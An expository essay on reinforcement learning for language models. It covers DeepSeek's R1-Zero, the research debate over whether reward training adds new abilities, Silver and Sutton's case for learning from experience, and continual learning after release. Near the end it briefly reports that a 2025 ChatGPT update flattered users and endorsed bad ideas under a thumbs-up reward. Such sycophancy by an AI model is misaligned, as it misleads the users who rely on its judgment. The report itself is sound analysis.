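DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which it used to train smaller models, had a predecessor called R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by training a pretrained language model with rewards alone, skipping the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, R1-Zero did not start from random weights. The pretrained model had already learned from trillions of tokens of text, and DeepSeek later acknowledged that some of the web pages in that text contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

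For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. A program gave a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't, with a further reward for keeping to the required layout. The correction for each solution depended on how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

If four of the 16 solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution gets about +1.73, which makes its tokens more likely, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, none differs from the mean, so the model learns nothing from the question.

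The pretraining was essential because a language model needs to be able to solve some problems before rewards can make it better. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would produce a particular five-token answer about once in $3\times10^{23}$ attempts, so it would almost never be rewarded. AlphaGo Zero didn't have this difficulty because it played against itself and could win half its games.

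R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose during training from 15.6% to 71.0% according to DeepSeek's first report, or to 77.9% according to the version in *Nature*. When the model answered each problem many times and submitted its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. As training went on, its solutions grew longer and it began to check its work and try other approaches, though this stage of training included no examples of either. It may well have picked up these habits from internet text in which people think aloud.

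The solutions were hard to read, however, and often mixed English with Chinese. Rewarding right answers does not encourage clear writing. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started again from the pretrained model and first fine-tuned it on several thousand readable solutions, many of them cleaned-up versions of R1-Zero's own. After this stage alone, the model scored 59.0% on AIME. Further training, with another round of examples and with rewards that included one for keeping to a single language, raised the score to 79.8%. The examples hardly improved the final mathematics score, but they made R1 far better at ordinary requests.

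### Whether rewards add abilities or draw them out

Since R1-Zero began with so much knowledge, it isn't obvious that the rewards taught it anything new. In April 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this by allowing models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

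$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Before training with rewards, a model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it might solve the first 90% of the time and the second never. With one attempt at each problem, its average would rise from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the original model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only the first, for a score of 50%.

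Yue and colleagues found that, across several families of models, training with rewards improved the first attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. They concluded that the rewards had made the models more likely to use solutions they could already produce, and had narrowed the range of solutions. Distillation from a stronger model did add new solutions.

A few weeks later, Rulin Shao and colleagues found even stranger evidence when they rewarded a Qwen model at random, whether or not its answers were right. Its score on a mathematics test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of this ability. But random rewards didn't work on models from other families, so it is risky to draw general conclusions about training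 with rewards from Qwen.

Others thought Yue's test overstated the original models' ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right one by luck. Yue and colleagues had read some of the solutions and found sound reasoning among them. Xumeng Wen and colleagues used another model to check the reasoning as well as the answers, and found that by this measure, training with rewards helped no matter how many attempts they allowed.

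Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia argued that most experiments had stopped too early. They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some of the puzzles, the original model failed in every attempt and the trained one nearly always succeeded. The gains were smallest where the original model was already good, as in much of mathematics. The original model had been distilled from R1, so it also began with knowledge taken from another model.

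A controlled experiment from December 2025 may explain much of the disagreement. Charlie Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon trained small models from random weights on artificial reasoning problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Training with rewards produced new abilities when the problems were a little harder than those in pretraining, but not when they were much harder or when the model could already do them. The models could also transfer their reasoning to a new kind of setting, but only if pretraining had included some examples of that setting, around 1% of the data. The experiment is better evidence than Schank's story about Dickens for his view that a learner can learn only things slightly above his present level.

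So the rewards can add abilities, at least by combining or extending skills the model already has, but there is no good evidence that they can replace pretraining. The dispute is hard to settle for large commercial models because nobody outside the companies can check what the pretraining covered.

### The case for experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", argued in their April 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that AI companies had used up most of the high-quality text, and that a machine that learns from people can't easily go beyond what people know. They proposed machines that learn over months or years from the results of their own actions, such as an assistant that learns from whether its user's sleep and fitness improve.

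They argued that the reward should come from an action's results rather than from someone's opinion beforehand. An expert can judge a cake recipe by reading it, but asking the people who ate the cake is better. The same argument applies to reasoning, they said. A machine trained to imitate human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained the physical world by spirits. However well it imitated people, it would have needed experiments to find out that it was wrong.

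DeepMind's AlphaProof, which proves theorems in a formal language, is one of their own examples, but it only partly fits the argument. It learned from about a hundred thousand human-written proofs before generating about a hundred million through trial and error.

Sutton took a harder line in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel that September. He said that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen, and has no goal in the world that would make an action right or wrong. Patel suggested that a language model could still give a machine a sensible starting point for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed because he thought that nothing counts as prior knowledge without a goal. He also denied that children learn mainly by imitation, and thought that researchers who begin with human knowledge tend to have trouble moving beyond it.

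Silver has since tried to build a machine on these lines. He left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest ever first round of investment. The British government's Sovereign AI (2026) is an investor. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, say the company plans to build a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." They work for Sequoia, another investor, so they have a reason to be enthusiastic.

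Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* reports that Ineffable will use one of the world's largest clusters of Nvidia's newest processors, and that observers consider its method unproven outside closed games. Ineffable seems to have published no results by December 2026. Three of the colleagues who joined Silver had worked with him on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 human games, because random play would almost never have found a sensible strategy.

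Patel answered Sutton in an essay the following month. He pointed out that AlphaGo was already superhuman although it had started from human games, so they hadn't stopped it from improving. He saw imitation and reinforcement learning as stages of one process, and compared pretraining to fossil fuel, which people needed to reach anything better even if it may not last. Karpathy's comparison of pretraining with evolution leads to much the same conclusion.

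A learner can exceed the people it imitates, up to a point. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. The network reached a rating of about 1,500, because different players make different mistakes and it learned the moves most of them would agree on. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained on games by players rated up to 1,500, which they attributed to less variety in those games. This kind of averaging removes careless errors, but it can't produce an idea that none of the players had.

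Silver and Sutton are probably right that a machine needs experience to go far beyond what people know, and Go is good evidence for this. Their case for starting without human records is much weaker. In Minecraft and in mathematics, the learner got its first successes from human records, and nobody has yet shown another way to get those successes in a subject that has neither a simulator nor an evenly matched opponent. AlphaGo Zero's advantage over AlphaGo Master suggests that using human records can make a machine slightly weaker in the end, but this is a much smaller disadvantage than never getting started.

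### What machines learn after release

Schank wanted a machine that keeps changing as it is used. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, similarly defines "cumulative intelligence" as requiring lifelong learning alongside whatever the learner is doing. He considers pretraining only an approximation of this because it finishes the learning before the real work begins.

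The leading chatbots work around this by using notes. Within a conversation, a model can use anything the user has told it, although its weights stay the same. Since 2024, ChatGPT has also been able to store facts about a user and add them to the model's input in later conversations. If you tell it that you don't eat meat, it can recommend a suitable restaurant next month. But the notes change only what the model reads. Accumulating them mostly gives it more information to look up, rather than improving its skill the way a hundred evenings of work improve a waiter's.

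Changing the weights is harder, because new training tends to damage old knowledge. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tried SEAL, a method in which a language model writes its own study notes on a passage and then trains on them. The model learned by trial and error which notes worked. After training on its notes, it answered 47% of questions about the passage without looking at it, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. But as it studied more passages, it gradually forgot the earlier ones. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, still listed continual learning and better memory among the breakthroughs that might be necessary, according to *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*.

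Some narrower products already learn from use. Cursor, which makes a code editor, reported in September 2025 that it was retraining its code-suggestion model several times a day, with rewards based on whether users accepted the suggestions. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Code suggestion suits this method because the model makes hundreds of millions of suggestions a day, and users accept or reject each one within seconds.

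Users of a general chatbot give less reliable feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because the model had started to flatter people and agree with bad ideas. OpenAI thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings had contributed. In 2016 Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter, within a day because they had taught it to post racist messages. Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from real consequences, which might avoid some of these problems, but a user's approval is also a real consequence.

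Schank also wanted the machine to ask questions. Chatbots can do this, and OpenAI's research tool often asks what the user wants before it starts. But chatbots tend to guess when they should ask. In 2025 Philippe Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks both with complete instructions at once and with the details spread over several turns of a conversation. On average, the models scored 39% lower when the details were spread out. They often answered before they had the details, and then kept that answer when the details arrived.
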